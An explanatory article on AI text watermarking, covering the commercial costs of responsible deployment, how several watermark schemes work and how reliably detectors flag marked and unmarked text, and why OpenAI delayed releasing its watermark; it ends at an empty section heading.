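# Responsible deployment and commercial viability at AI companies

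## What does responsible deployment cost a company, and who benefits from it?

AI companies can often make a product safer, or its use easier to trace, in ways that lose them customers or money. The best-documented case is the text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers cannot see but a detector with the right key can find. Readers and teachers want AI-written text to be identifiable, but many paying customers do not, and those who dislike the watermark can switch to a company that leaves it out.

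Responsible deployment means releasing an AI product with measures that limit harm to users and others, even when those measures hurt the company's business. Commercial viability is a company's ability to win enough users, revenue and investment to keep operating and competing. The two often go together, since a chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms both patients and sales. They conflict when a measure protects people at the expense of the provider, the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market.

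*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets a standard for responsible development, which is closely related to responsible deployment. A system meets the standard if most people would tolerate its risk of harm, given how severe the harm would be, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimate. A company can fall short by releasing a dangerous system, or by releasing one that turns out to be harmless but that nobody checked. Meeting the standard involves testing, studying the likely social impact before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a product. The standard depends heavily on what "most people" would tolerate, and in the case of watermarks, the people who read AI-generated text and the people who pay for it may disagree.

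### Four costs

A safety measure can drive users away even when it costs almost nothing to run. In August 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that it would watermark the text of future models to comply with EU law. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the method has no practical impact on quality, has a negligible effect on speed, and needs no extra tokens, the units of text that a model produces. Gruber (2026) still objected in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, calling it unacceptable for a tool to "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" to hide clues about a text's origin. Nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed in 2023 said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival did not, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures quoted in Willison's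 *4th August 2024* (2024).

Responsible deployment can also make the product itself less capable. Askell and colleagues give the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars, which makes them safer but slower. At the extreme, a company declines to build a lucrative product, such as a facial recognition system that might undermine civil liberties. Watermarks can also make a model's output worse. If a marking method biases the model towards certain words, the text may become less fluent or less useful for a later task, and a stronger mark can reduce quality further, as *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) explains, though the size of the loss depends on the design.

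Safety work also takes computing and staff. Companies have to collect and clean data, test the system, and study how it might affect people outside the company. Sometimes they must first do basic research to find out whether the system can be made reliable. With watermarks, most of the expense comes from work other than the marking itself. A detector that the public can use adds engineering and cryptographic work, and methods that mark a text through its meaning can need extra computing.

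The last cost is delay. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The harm from a delay depends on the value of being first. An early company can lock in customers who find it tedious to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. But latecomers can copy the leader's research, know more about what customers want, and face less uncertainty about regulation. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may bring little advantage in AI, in which case a company gives up less by waiting. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* still treats delay as a risk for investors, advising prospective shareholders to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from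 its most capable models.

When a company calls a measure too expensive, the remedy depends on which problem it has in mind. Better engineering can reduce the computing bill or the loss of quality, but it does little to satisfy a customer who objects to the measure's purpose.

### Three groups who may benefit

Responsible deployment may benefit a product's users, other people the product affects, or the company itself. A filter that stops a chatbot from recommending a dangerous dose of medicine protects the user from harm and the company from a lawsuit. A filter that stops an image generator from making a fake nude from a stranger's photograph protects the stranger but denies the user the image they requested.

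Text watermarks mostly benefit third parties. They can help a teacher check an essay or a reader find out whether a person wrote a review, and neither needs to be a customer of the company that marked the text. The subscriber who asked for the essay gets the same essay with a mark in it. There is already demand for such checks. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a newspaper account of "widespread concerns about students using artificial intelligence to cheat" at a time when OpenAI had a working detector that it had not released.

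*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) finds some reputational value in watermarks, since a provider that marks its output can present itself as responsible, but warns that early adopters risk losing users to competitors who offer unmarked text. A working watermark also produces evidence that a particular company's tool helped make something, possibly something shameful. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) observes that in some situations AI providers will have little motivation to generate such evidence, even when the audience wants it.

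### Harms that customers notice and harms to everyone else

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer of a product. Askell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. The driver can respond by buying another make next time, but a pedestrian who never bought from Volkswagen can't take business away from the company.

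A company that looks only at its own accounts may reject a safeguard that would benefit society as a whole. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million, saves it $4 million on fixing failures, and prevents $20 million of harm to people who are not its customers. Installing it would leave society $14 million better off overall but the company $6 million worse off, so the company probably won't install it. If the same harm would instead fall on paying customers, who would leave or sue, the company would have a strong financial reason to install the safeguard.

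Customers give a company a commercial reason to fix the harms they notice, because they can stop buying, pay less, or damage its reputation by complaining. The company also has to consider fines and litigation. All of these pressures depend on information about the harm. Most buyers of an AI system cannot inspect it, just as a passenger cannot inspect the software that flies an aeroplane, so even a harm to customers may go unpunished for a while if they cannot see it or tell what caused it.

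Companies face even less pressure to protect third parties. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and gives the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. A victim could in principle sue the company for damages, but may struggle to connect the harm to any design choice because responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the business that built an application on it, and the user. Microsoft responded to this kind of problem in 2018 by asking for regulation of facial recognition. Without liability or regulation, safeguards against misuse might cost a company more than they earn it, even if it would prefer to build them.

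There can be a shortfall even when no stranger is involved. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to one language model to several competing businesses. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. In the model each agency's cost per unit of output is

a + b/nᵝ

where *n* is the effective amount of data that went into safety training, *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how much an imperfectly trained one adds, and *β* reflects how easily the model learns. Every additional batch of data prevents fewer accidents than the batch before, so there is a point at which more safety no longer pays for itself. The provider may stop before it gets there. It invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, and the fees return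 to it only part of what the safer model is worth to its customers. The agencies generally err in the other direction and spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole, since an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs than its competitors.

Tsoy analyzes only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. Tsoy also models accidents only as reputational losses or penalties for the agencies, so any harm to outsiders that nobody pays for would widen the gap.

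None of this proves that AI companies spend too little on safety. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on economic theory and studies of other industries. But it argued that, over a longer period, a company that releases risky models may lose its users' trust, which would give it a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. People in companies also have motives besides profit. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven firm as a worst case and say they do not find it plausible.

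### Two ethical positions

One view is that a company must adopt a measure that would protect third parties even if it really would lose business by doing so, because nobody may profit from harm they could have prevented. The people who bear the harm never agreed to it and receive no share of the revenue. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that a competitor would have done the same, since companies in a competitive market can nearly always say that, and it would justify nearly anything.

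This view has two difficulties. First, almost every useful product causes some harm that its maker could prevent if it spent enough, so the principle needs a threshold, and the standard of tolerable risk is one candidate. Second, safeguards can themselves do harm. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it was hesitating over its text watermark partly because the watermark could stigmatise the use of AI as a writing aid by non-native English speakers. Such a reason can be convenient for a company and still be a good one. Anyone who holds that companies must prevent harm has to count the harm that safeguards cause as well as the harm they prevent.

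The opposing view is that a careful company that fails protects nobody and leaves its customers to less careful firms. Anthropic has made this argument more fully than most in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out its intentions for its models. The document calls the company's existence "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It describes commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission, since that success pays for research on the most advanced models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

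Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its published policy on catastrophic risks, applies the same reasoning to pauses in development, arguing that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It justified the new version of February 2026 as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

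The two views disagree less often than it may seem. Under both, a company is wrong to drop a safeguard it could have afforded to keep. Anyone who defends a concession because it keeps a careful company in business has to show that the loss it avoids is real, that this loss would threaten the company's position, and that staying in the market does more good than the concession does harm.

### What the case for staying in the market must show

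There can be surprisingly little evidence that the loss is real. People who say in a survey that they would use a product less may not actually do so. Their alternatives may also change, since other large developers have signed the same EU code as Anthropic and are due to mark their text too, which leaves unhappy customers with fewer places to go. On pauses, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though it considers it likely enough to prepare for. A company may reasonably act on such a forecast, because waiting until customers have left would be too late, but it should be able to say which customers it expects to lose and to which competitors.

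A company may be able to absorb a real loss. Morningstar put Anthropic's value at $965 billion based on its most recent funding round, and a company of that size does not fail because some subscribers dislike a watermark, though a start-up with a few months of cash might. Anthropic's version of the argument is that a developer who falls behind loses the ability to do useful safety research and to influence others, even if it doesn't go bankrupt. This is plausible, but companies can invoke this version much more easily, because almost any loss of revenue or speed weakens a company's position a little.

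The comparison of good and harm is the hardest part. Let *G* be the good that the company does over and above what would happen if others took its place, *H* the harm that the concession causes, and *p* the amount by which the concession lowers the company's chance of losing its position. The concession is worth making only if

*p* × *G* > *H*

A company can easily forget to multiply *G*, all the good it will ever do, by *p*, the amount by which dropping a safeguard reduces its chance of failure. If dropping a safeguard reduces that chance from 5% to 4%, the company is justified in counting only one hundredth of *G* against the harm from dropping it.

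*G* can also change. It depends on the company being more careful than whoever would replace it. Every concession narrows that difference, so a series of concessions that each look justified can remove the reason for making them. Critics think something like this has already happened. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of the case that Anthropic's leaders broke or quietly walked back key safety commitments, and that staff should regard it as a normal AI company racing to build more capable models. If that is right, *G* is small and the argument fails even where the commercial threat is real. Anthropic would answer that its research and its influence on policy keep *G* large. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, and the company estimating *G* has a financial stake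 in the result.

*H* should include the effect on other companies, because a rival that sees a careful firm give way has one more reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2019: treating companies as though they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

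## How does a text watermark work, and how well?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 entries or more, and the software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, a sentence starts "The weather today was cold and", and the next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey" but almost certainly won't be "sugary". If the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "grey" if the number is below 0.6 and "overcast" otherwise.

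A text watermark controls that random draw. The provider keeps a secret key, which is a very large number. Before each token, the software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The output is a seed, which influences the choice of the next token. Anyone with the key can later recompute the seed at every position in a finished text and check whether the tokens agree with the seeds more often than they would by chance. The check usually takes little computation because it doesn't require running the model.

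Watermarking schemes differ in how they use the seed, which affects how easily a detector finds the watermark and whether the watermark changes what the model tends to write.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) uses the seed to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green list" and a "red list". The software adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, converts the scores back into probabilities, and draws a token as usual. Setting δ to 2 multiplies the odds of drawing a green token by about 7.4, so a 50% chance becomes 88%. A red token that had a 99% chance still comes up 93% of the time, so the watermark rarely interferes where there is only one sensible word. A simpler version of the scheme banned red tokens altogether, which could leave a model unable to write "Obama" after "Barack".

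To check a text, the detector counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (*G* − γ*T*)/√(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would give, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation. Take a text of 200 tokens with 130 green ones, where half the vocabulary is green. Chance would give 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2. Unmarked text should score above 4 only about three times in 100,000. In a 20-token message, the same proportion of green tokens would give a z of only 1.3, which could easily be luck.

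Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, by generating about 500 texts of 200 tokens each from news-style prompts. The texts averaged about 160 green tokens, and 98.4% of them scored above 4. Most of the rest were predictable texts, typically ones in which the model repeated human writing it had memorised.

The green list distorts the model's output. For example, a token with a probability of 99% comes up 99.9% of the time when it is green and its alternatives are red, and 93% of the time when the colours are reversed. The average is about 96.5%, so the unlikely alternatives appear roughly three and a half times as often as they would without the watermark.

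### Keyed random numbers

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 to leave the probabilities alone and replace only the random number. In his scheme, the hash function gives each candidate token its own number *r* between 0 and 1. The software writes the token with the largest value of

*r*^(1/*p*)

where *p* is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "grey" gets an *r* of 0.5 and "overcast" gets 0.8. The results are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 for "grey" and 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.57 for "overcast", so the software writes "overcast" even though "grey" was likelier. After a different run of words the numbers would be different too. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should.

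*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the detector looks up the *r* of every token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − *r*). The average per token is 1 in unmarked text and higher in marked text, because a token with a high *r* was more likely to be chosen. Even a choice between two equally likely tokens raises the average to 1.5, so 200 such choices would add up to about 300, compared with about 200, plus or minus 14, for unmarked text. If the model is certain of the next token, that token is chosen whatever its *r* is, and the average stays at 1.

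An awkward side effect of the scheme is that a user who enters the same prompt twice tends to get the same answer, because the key and the preceding words now determine every choice (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*).

### Tournaments

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted for Claude, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same token can be drawn more than once. The seed gives each token a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher score for that round advances, with ties settled at random.

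Suppose the software draws four candidates to complete the sentence about the weather: "grey", "overcast", "grey" again and "wet". The seed produces these scores:

| Word | Round 1 score | Round 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| grey | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 1 | 0 |
| wet | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, "overcast" beats one "grey", and "wet" beats the other. In the final, "wet" beats "overcast" by 1 to 0, so the software writes "wet". The detector later finds that "wet" scored 1 in both rounds. It averages these scores across all rounds and tokens in the text. A text without the watermark should average about 0.5.

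Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Actually running a tournament of that size would require more than a billion entrants, so in practice it is easier to calculate how each round changes the probabilities. Extra rounds make the watermark easier to detect, but with diminishing returns, because each round uses up some of the available randomness.

With two competitors in each match, the tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. The scores are random, so each competitor is equally likely to win, and the result is equivalent to a single draw from the model. With three competitors, the probabilities change. Suppose "grey" enters twice and "wet" once. A fair pick would give "grey" an 8 in 12 chance, but both copies of "grey" have the same score and so win or lose together, which reduces its chance to 7 in 12. Larger matches therefore favour rarer words, but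 they also leave a stronger watermark.

If the same four tokens recur within a response, they produce the same seed, and the watermark could push the model into a loop. To prevent this, SynthID-Text can leave out the watermark at those positions. With this setting, the watermark does not change the probability of any whole response on average, though a user who asks for several responses to one prompt will see somewhat less variety.

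OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, is designed to keep that variety. It sorts the vocabulary into groups and uses the key to make some groups more likely at each step, but limits how much of the model's randomness the key can replace. It then draws a token at random from the adjusted probabilities, so the same prompt can still lead to different answers. The adjustments cancel out on average, so textGrain, like Aaronson's scheme and the two-competitor tournament, does not distort the output.

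### Does the watermark make the text worse?

The largest test of quality took place on Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google sent some queries at random to a model with the SynthID-Text watermark and an equal number to the same model without it, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. Dathathri and colleagues also asked human raters to compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

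An article on the technology news site 404 Media criticizes such studies for using judges who are data scientists or people who ask AI to write for them, rather than people who care about writing. This is a fair criticism of the Gemini test. Each user rated a single response without seeing the alternative, and a thumbs-down is a crude way to report slightly worse wording. The mathematical evidence is stronger. If the watermark leaves each word's probability unchanged, it has no tendency to pick worse words, however careful the reader is.

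That argument holds only on average over many keys. A provider may use one key for everything, in which case the watermark always favours the same words after a given run of four tokens, though few readers would see the same run often enough to notice. The argument also covers only schemes that preserve the probabilities. Gruber's complaint that a tool should not give up "an iota" of quality applies fairly well to the green list, but it is much harder to sustain against a two-competitor tournament.

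More recent evidence is mixed. A study for the European Commission (2026) concluded that the marking methods it examined did not significantly lower text quality and cost little to run compared with generating the text. *EntroBench* (2026), a benchmark covering several kinds of task, found a clear trade-off between how detectable a watermark is and how useful the output is. The size of the trade-off varied with the task and with how predictable the text was. A provider can therefore truthfully say that watermarks need not reduce quality, but this tells customers little unless the provider also discloses its method and settings.

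Watermarking slows text generation only slightly. Dathathri and colleagues measured an open Google model at 15.527 milliseconds per token without a watermark and 15.615 with a 30-round tournament, an increase of 0.57%. The percentage is smaller for larger models, because they take longer over each token while the tournament takes the same time. But commercial systems often save time by having a small model propose several tokens for the large model to accept or reject. Combining the watermark with this method can either preserve the speed, which may weaken the mark, or preserve the mark, which may slow the system down.

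### How much text does a detector need?

OpenAI published test results for textGrain in October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The tests aimed for a false positive rate of 1%, meaning the detector should wrongly report a watermark in one out of 100 unmarked texts. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics.

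Mathematics is hard to watermark because a watermark can only work where the model has a real choice of what to write next. After "2 + 2 =", the next word has to be "4", and after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", it has to be "Mathematica". Computer code has the same problem because, apart from variable names and comments, most of its symbols have to be exact. Ordinary prose is also more predictable than it looks. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, developed watermarks for predictable text and found that a single token had a probability above one half in over 90% of cases.

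Light proofreading leaves little trace of a watermark for a different reason. If someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar and punctuation of an essay, nearly all the words are still the writer's own, and there may be too few corrections to detect a watermark. In a translation, however, Claude chooses every word, so the text carries a watermark even if a person wrote the original.

Better models may make detection harder. Dathathri and colleagues observe that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain about the next token, and that training a model on human feedback can make its output more uniform. This is one reason not to compare textGrain's 80% directly with the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported for texts of the same length. Kirchenbauer's team used a much older and smaller model, as well as different prompts and a scheme that distorts the output.

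Editing weakens the watermark considerably. After changes to 25% of the words, textGrain's detection rate fell to 17%. This is partly because the seed depends on the four preceding tokens as well as the key, so a token still matches its seed only if it and the four tokens before it all survive. If the changes fall at random and each affects one token, the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, which means roughly three quarters of the signal is lost. *EntroBench* found that even common, innocent user behaviour can substantially weaken a watermark.

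Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied the same problem mathematically. They consider a text of *n* tokens. The share of tokens that still carry the mark after editing shrinks like *n*⁻ᵖ, so a larger *p* means heavier editing. The model's uncertainty about each token shrinks like *n*⁻ᑫ, so a larger *q* means more predictable text. Aaronson's scheme remains detectable in principle as long as 2*p* + *q* < 1. The basic version of textGrain requires 2*p* + 2*q* < 1, which is stricter whenever *q* is above zero. With *q* = 0.4, for example, Aaronson's scheme tolerates a *p* below 0.3, while textGrain needs a *p* below 0.1.

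These limits describe what happens as texts become very long and don't show how many school essays a detector will catch. OpenAI says that in its own comparisons textGrain did at least as well as the other methods, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figures for these comparisons. Both findings could be right, since a scheme can do well on ordinary passages and still be worse on text that is both predictable and heavily edited.

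Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of a text watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) describes complaints from some users that the mark is too easy to remove to be useful and from others that nobody can escape it, but neither complaint is quite right. Someone who learns enough about a watermark may also be able to imitate it and make a person's writing look like a model's.

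### How often does a detector flag unmarked text?

A false positive rate of 1% can mean either the average over all the keys a provider could have chosen or the rate for the key it actually uses. Dao and colleagues give the example of a scheme in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, but a provider that draws one of the bad keys will wrongly flag one human-written text in ten.

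Researchers tested 1,000 keys for each of several schemes on collections of unmarked text, and counted a key as bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of the texts in a collection when the target was 1%. For the green-list scheme, 14.7% of keys were bad on the worst collection. Common phrases are one cause, because the original scheme bases its lists on just the previous token. A key that happens to put many common nouns on the green list after "the" will raise the score of almost any English text. Basing the seed on four tokens removes most bad keys on ordinary prose, but it also makes the watermark more fragile when someone edits the text.

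textGrain did better, with an average of 1% and at most 4.5% of keys bad on any collection, although some keys exceeded twice the advertised rate. SynthID-Text had a more serious problem. The version of its detector that Dao and colleagues believe is in use has no theoretical baseline, so its operator has to set the threshold from samples of unmarked text. When they set it using ordinary web pages, it worked well on other pages from the same collection. On Python code every key was bad, and the average key flagged over a third of the unmarked programs.

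The detectors that companies run are not public. Dao and colleagues had to rebuild the textGrain detector from OpenAI's technical report, and they could not confirm which SynthID-Text detector is in use. Google or Anthropic may have set their thresholds on a wider range of text, including code. But the result shows that a threshold can fail badly on text unlike the samples used to set it, and a public detector would receive essays, translations, reviews and code from all over the world.

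For schemes with a theoretical baseline, one remedy is to require much stronger evidence. For a target of 1%, Dao and colleagues use a cutoff that unmarked text would pass only 0.0025% of the time, averaged over keys. With that average, at most 0.5% of keys can have a false positive rate above 0.5%. The chance of drawing a bad key and the chance of a false flag from a good one then add up to no more than 1%. This cutoff eliminated the bad keys in their tests. On passages of 1,000 tokens, it reduced detection only from 98.6% to 95.3% for Aaronson's scheme and left textGrain at 99.9%. Detection falls more on short passages, which provide less evidence.

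### What a flag means

The share of flags that are right depends partly on how many of the texts carry a watermark, so it may be well below 99% even if the false positive rate really is 1%. Suppose a school checks 1,000 short essays with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The last column of the table assumes that students have edited their marked essays enough to lower detection to 17%.

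| | 200 essays marked | 20 essays marked | 20 essays marked, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 160 | 16 | 3.4 |
| Wrong flags | 8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 62% | 26% |

The detector makes about the same number of mistakes in each case, but when fewer essays carry the mark, those mistakes make up a larger share of its flags. Flags on code would be far less reliable. If 20 out of 1,000 programs were marked and the detector wrongly flagged a third of the rest, fewer than 6% of its flags would be right even if it caught all 20. Longer texts help because the school could require stronger evidence. At the z > 4 threshold for the green list, 980 unmarked essays should produce about 0.03 wrong flags, if the theoretical rate holds for the key in use.

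A correct flag also does not prove that Claude wrote the text. Anthropic says its watermark can show that Claude was probably involved at some point, but cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A student who wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it could get the same result as one who asked Claude to write the whole thing.

A negative result proves almost nothing about who wrote a text, so a watermark detector can't certify that a human did. In the example with 200 marked essays, the detector misses 40. An unflagged essay may also come from a model without a watermark, or from another company's model, since each provider has its own key. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks depend on providers acting together and are hard to enforce on open models, which people can run on their own computers. AI-detection software such as Pangram tries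 to cover these cases by looking for typical AI phrasing, which requires no key, but it offers no mathematical guarantee about false positives.

### Signed metadata

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. The main open standard is C2PA, which camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs also use. The record can hold more detail than a watermark, such as when the file was edited and who signed it. Any C2PA-compatible program can read it without a secret key, and checking the signature doesn't involve the statistical guesswork that produces false positives in a watermark detector.

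Metadata can easily become separated from the content. OpenAI notes that it can be lost when someone uploads a picture, takes a screenshot or changes the file format. OpenAI puts both C2PA metadata and an invisible SynthID watermark in its images because the watermark may survive when the metadata does not.

The problem is worse for text, because people usually copy and paste a chatbot's answer, and no file travels with the words. A text watermark is part of the wording, so it is copied too. The European Commission's study therefore favoured watermarks in the text itself, with metadata for structured formats. But *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared the available text watermarks with four standards drawn from EU rules and found that no method yet met all four.

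## Why did OpenAI keep its text watermark unreleased for years?

OpenAI had a working prototype of a text watermark in November 2022, the month it released ChatGPT. It first offered one to customers in October 2026, when EU law required it. In the years between, its staff worried about how easily people could remove the watermark, whom a detector might harm, and how many users would leave for a rival. Outsiders can't tell how much each worry counted inside the company, but they can assess how well each one justifies withholding the tool.

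### From prototype to stalemate

Aaronson made the case for watermarking that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Nearly every harmful use of GPT he could think of, from plagiarised essays to mass-produced blog comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, depended on hiding GPT's involvement. An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, had built the prototype, which seemed to need only a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal that text came from GPT. Aaronson hoped that future GPT releases would include the watermark, but OpenAI did not release it until October 2026.

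Another questioner asked whether competition would push companies to drop safety measures that cut into profits. Aaronson replied that internet companies had agreed on minimal standards before. Major search engines, for instance, respect robots.txt, a file website owners can use to ask them not to index a site. He thought watermarking could spread the same way if it proved cheap and did not hurt quality. But he said some safety measures make sense only while a few companies are years ahead of everyone else and all agree to behave responsibly.

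In January 2023, OpenAI released its first public detector because teachers and others were asking for help. It was a classifier, a program that guesses from a text's style whether an AI wrote it. OpenAI withdrew it that July. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidelines on AI-generated media, OpenAI (2024) blamed low accuracy and the risk that people would base serious decisions on the results despite its warnings. A watermark gives much better evidence than a classifier, but the episode gave OpenAI a reason to worry about how schools would use any detector.

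OpenAI also had to decide who could use the detector. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Aaronson said that publishing the key would let anyone check a text, but would also let a cheater keep editing until the detector stopped reporting a match. Someone could also add the watermark to offensive text and blame OpenAI for it. Keeping the key secret avoids this, but then everyone has to trust OpenAI's answers, even in a criminal case where the company might prefer not to find a match. Aaronson wanted a scheme with one key for checking and another for marking, but did not know how to build it.

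In August 2024 Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had been debating the watermark for about two years and could have released it about a year earlier. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one insider told them. According to The Decoder's summary (2024), OpenAI last discussed the method in early June 2024 and decided to evaluate less controversial alternatives. It also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation. At least some people at OpenAI apparently thought that without such a plan the company would risk its "credibility as responsible actors".

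### What "99.9% effective" meant

The *Journal* reported that the watermark was 99.9% effective when there was enough text. BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024) left out the condition and said that the tool could detect 99.9% of ChatGPT's text, which is a much bigger claim. For Aaronson's scheme, the number of tokens a detector needs grows in proportion to

log(1/α)/δ²

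where α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer and δ is the model's average uncertainty about each token. Lowering α from 1% to 0.1% takes only one and a half times as much text. Halving δ takes four times as much.

A detector can therefore reach almost any percentage if the text is long, varied and unedited, so the 99.9% figure is weak evidence of how well it would work on a short essay. It is also unclear whether the figure was the share of marked texts that the detector caught or the confidence of a match. The detection rate of about 80% that Rijo reported for textGrain in 2026 is easier to interpret because it comes with a text length and a false positive rate.

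### What the 2023 surveys asked

In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. This was probably the poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentioned in its case study. In a separate OpenAI survey of ChatGPT users that month, 69% expected tools for catching cheats to produce false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would "use ChatGPT less" if it marked its text and a competitor didn't. Willison (2024) quotes the *Journal*'s passage with these figures in full.

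Several news sites misreported the last result. BGR opened by saying that about a third of users "would stop using the chatbot", though it gave the correct wording further down. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reported that 30% said they would probably switch to a rival. Using ChatGPT less could have a much smaller effect than leaving. If 30% of users with average habits each used it a fifth less, total use would fall by 6%, compared with 30% if they all left. Some or all of the people who said they would use ChatGPT less may have planned to leave, but the survey doesn't show that any did.

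TechSpot kept "less often" but left out an equally important part of the question, that at least one competitor wouldn't mark its text when ChatGPT did. A student who wants to hand in an AI-written essay has an obvious reason to prefer that competitor. If every chatbot marked its text, the student could still write the essay unaided, accept the risk, or try to remove the mark, but couldn't avoid it simply by changing chatbots. Some people might still use all chatbots less, but the 30% figure can't show how large that loss would be, because the question was only about ChatGPT marking its text while a competitor didn't.

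Other industry observers expected this problem. *Watermarking is a No-Go*, an early commentary in the AI newsletter The Batch, argued that a company that marked its output would put itself at a disadvantage even if society benefited, and predicted that some companies would talk about developing watermarks without using them. In Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), Aaronson said that every company was "leery of doing this unilaterally" for fear of losing customers.

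The survey may also overstate what OpenAI would have lost by acting alone. Telling a pollster that you would use a product less is easier than switching to another chatbot, which means giving up a familiar tool, perhaps for a worse one, over a feature that users can't see. The question also drew attention to the watermark and to the rival without it, and many customers in a real market would know about neither. But the survey could understate the loss if people who used ChatGPT to cheat were reluctant to say that a watermark would bother them. OpenAI could have learned more from a trial in one country, with users told about the watermark, than from asking people to predict their own behaviour.

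The 69% result has a similar weakness as evidence against the watermark. OpenAI's unreliable classifier was still online that April, and people were finding passages of Shakespeare and the Bible that AI detectors labeled as machine-written. Users had good reason to distrust detection technology in general, but their answers don't measure how often this particular detector would have been wrong. The two surveys also don't contradict each other, because a person can want AI text to be detectable and still expect some false accusations.

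### The reasons OpenAI gave in public

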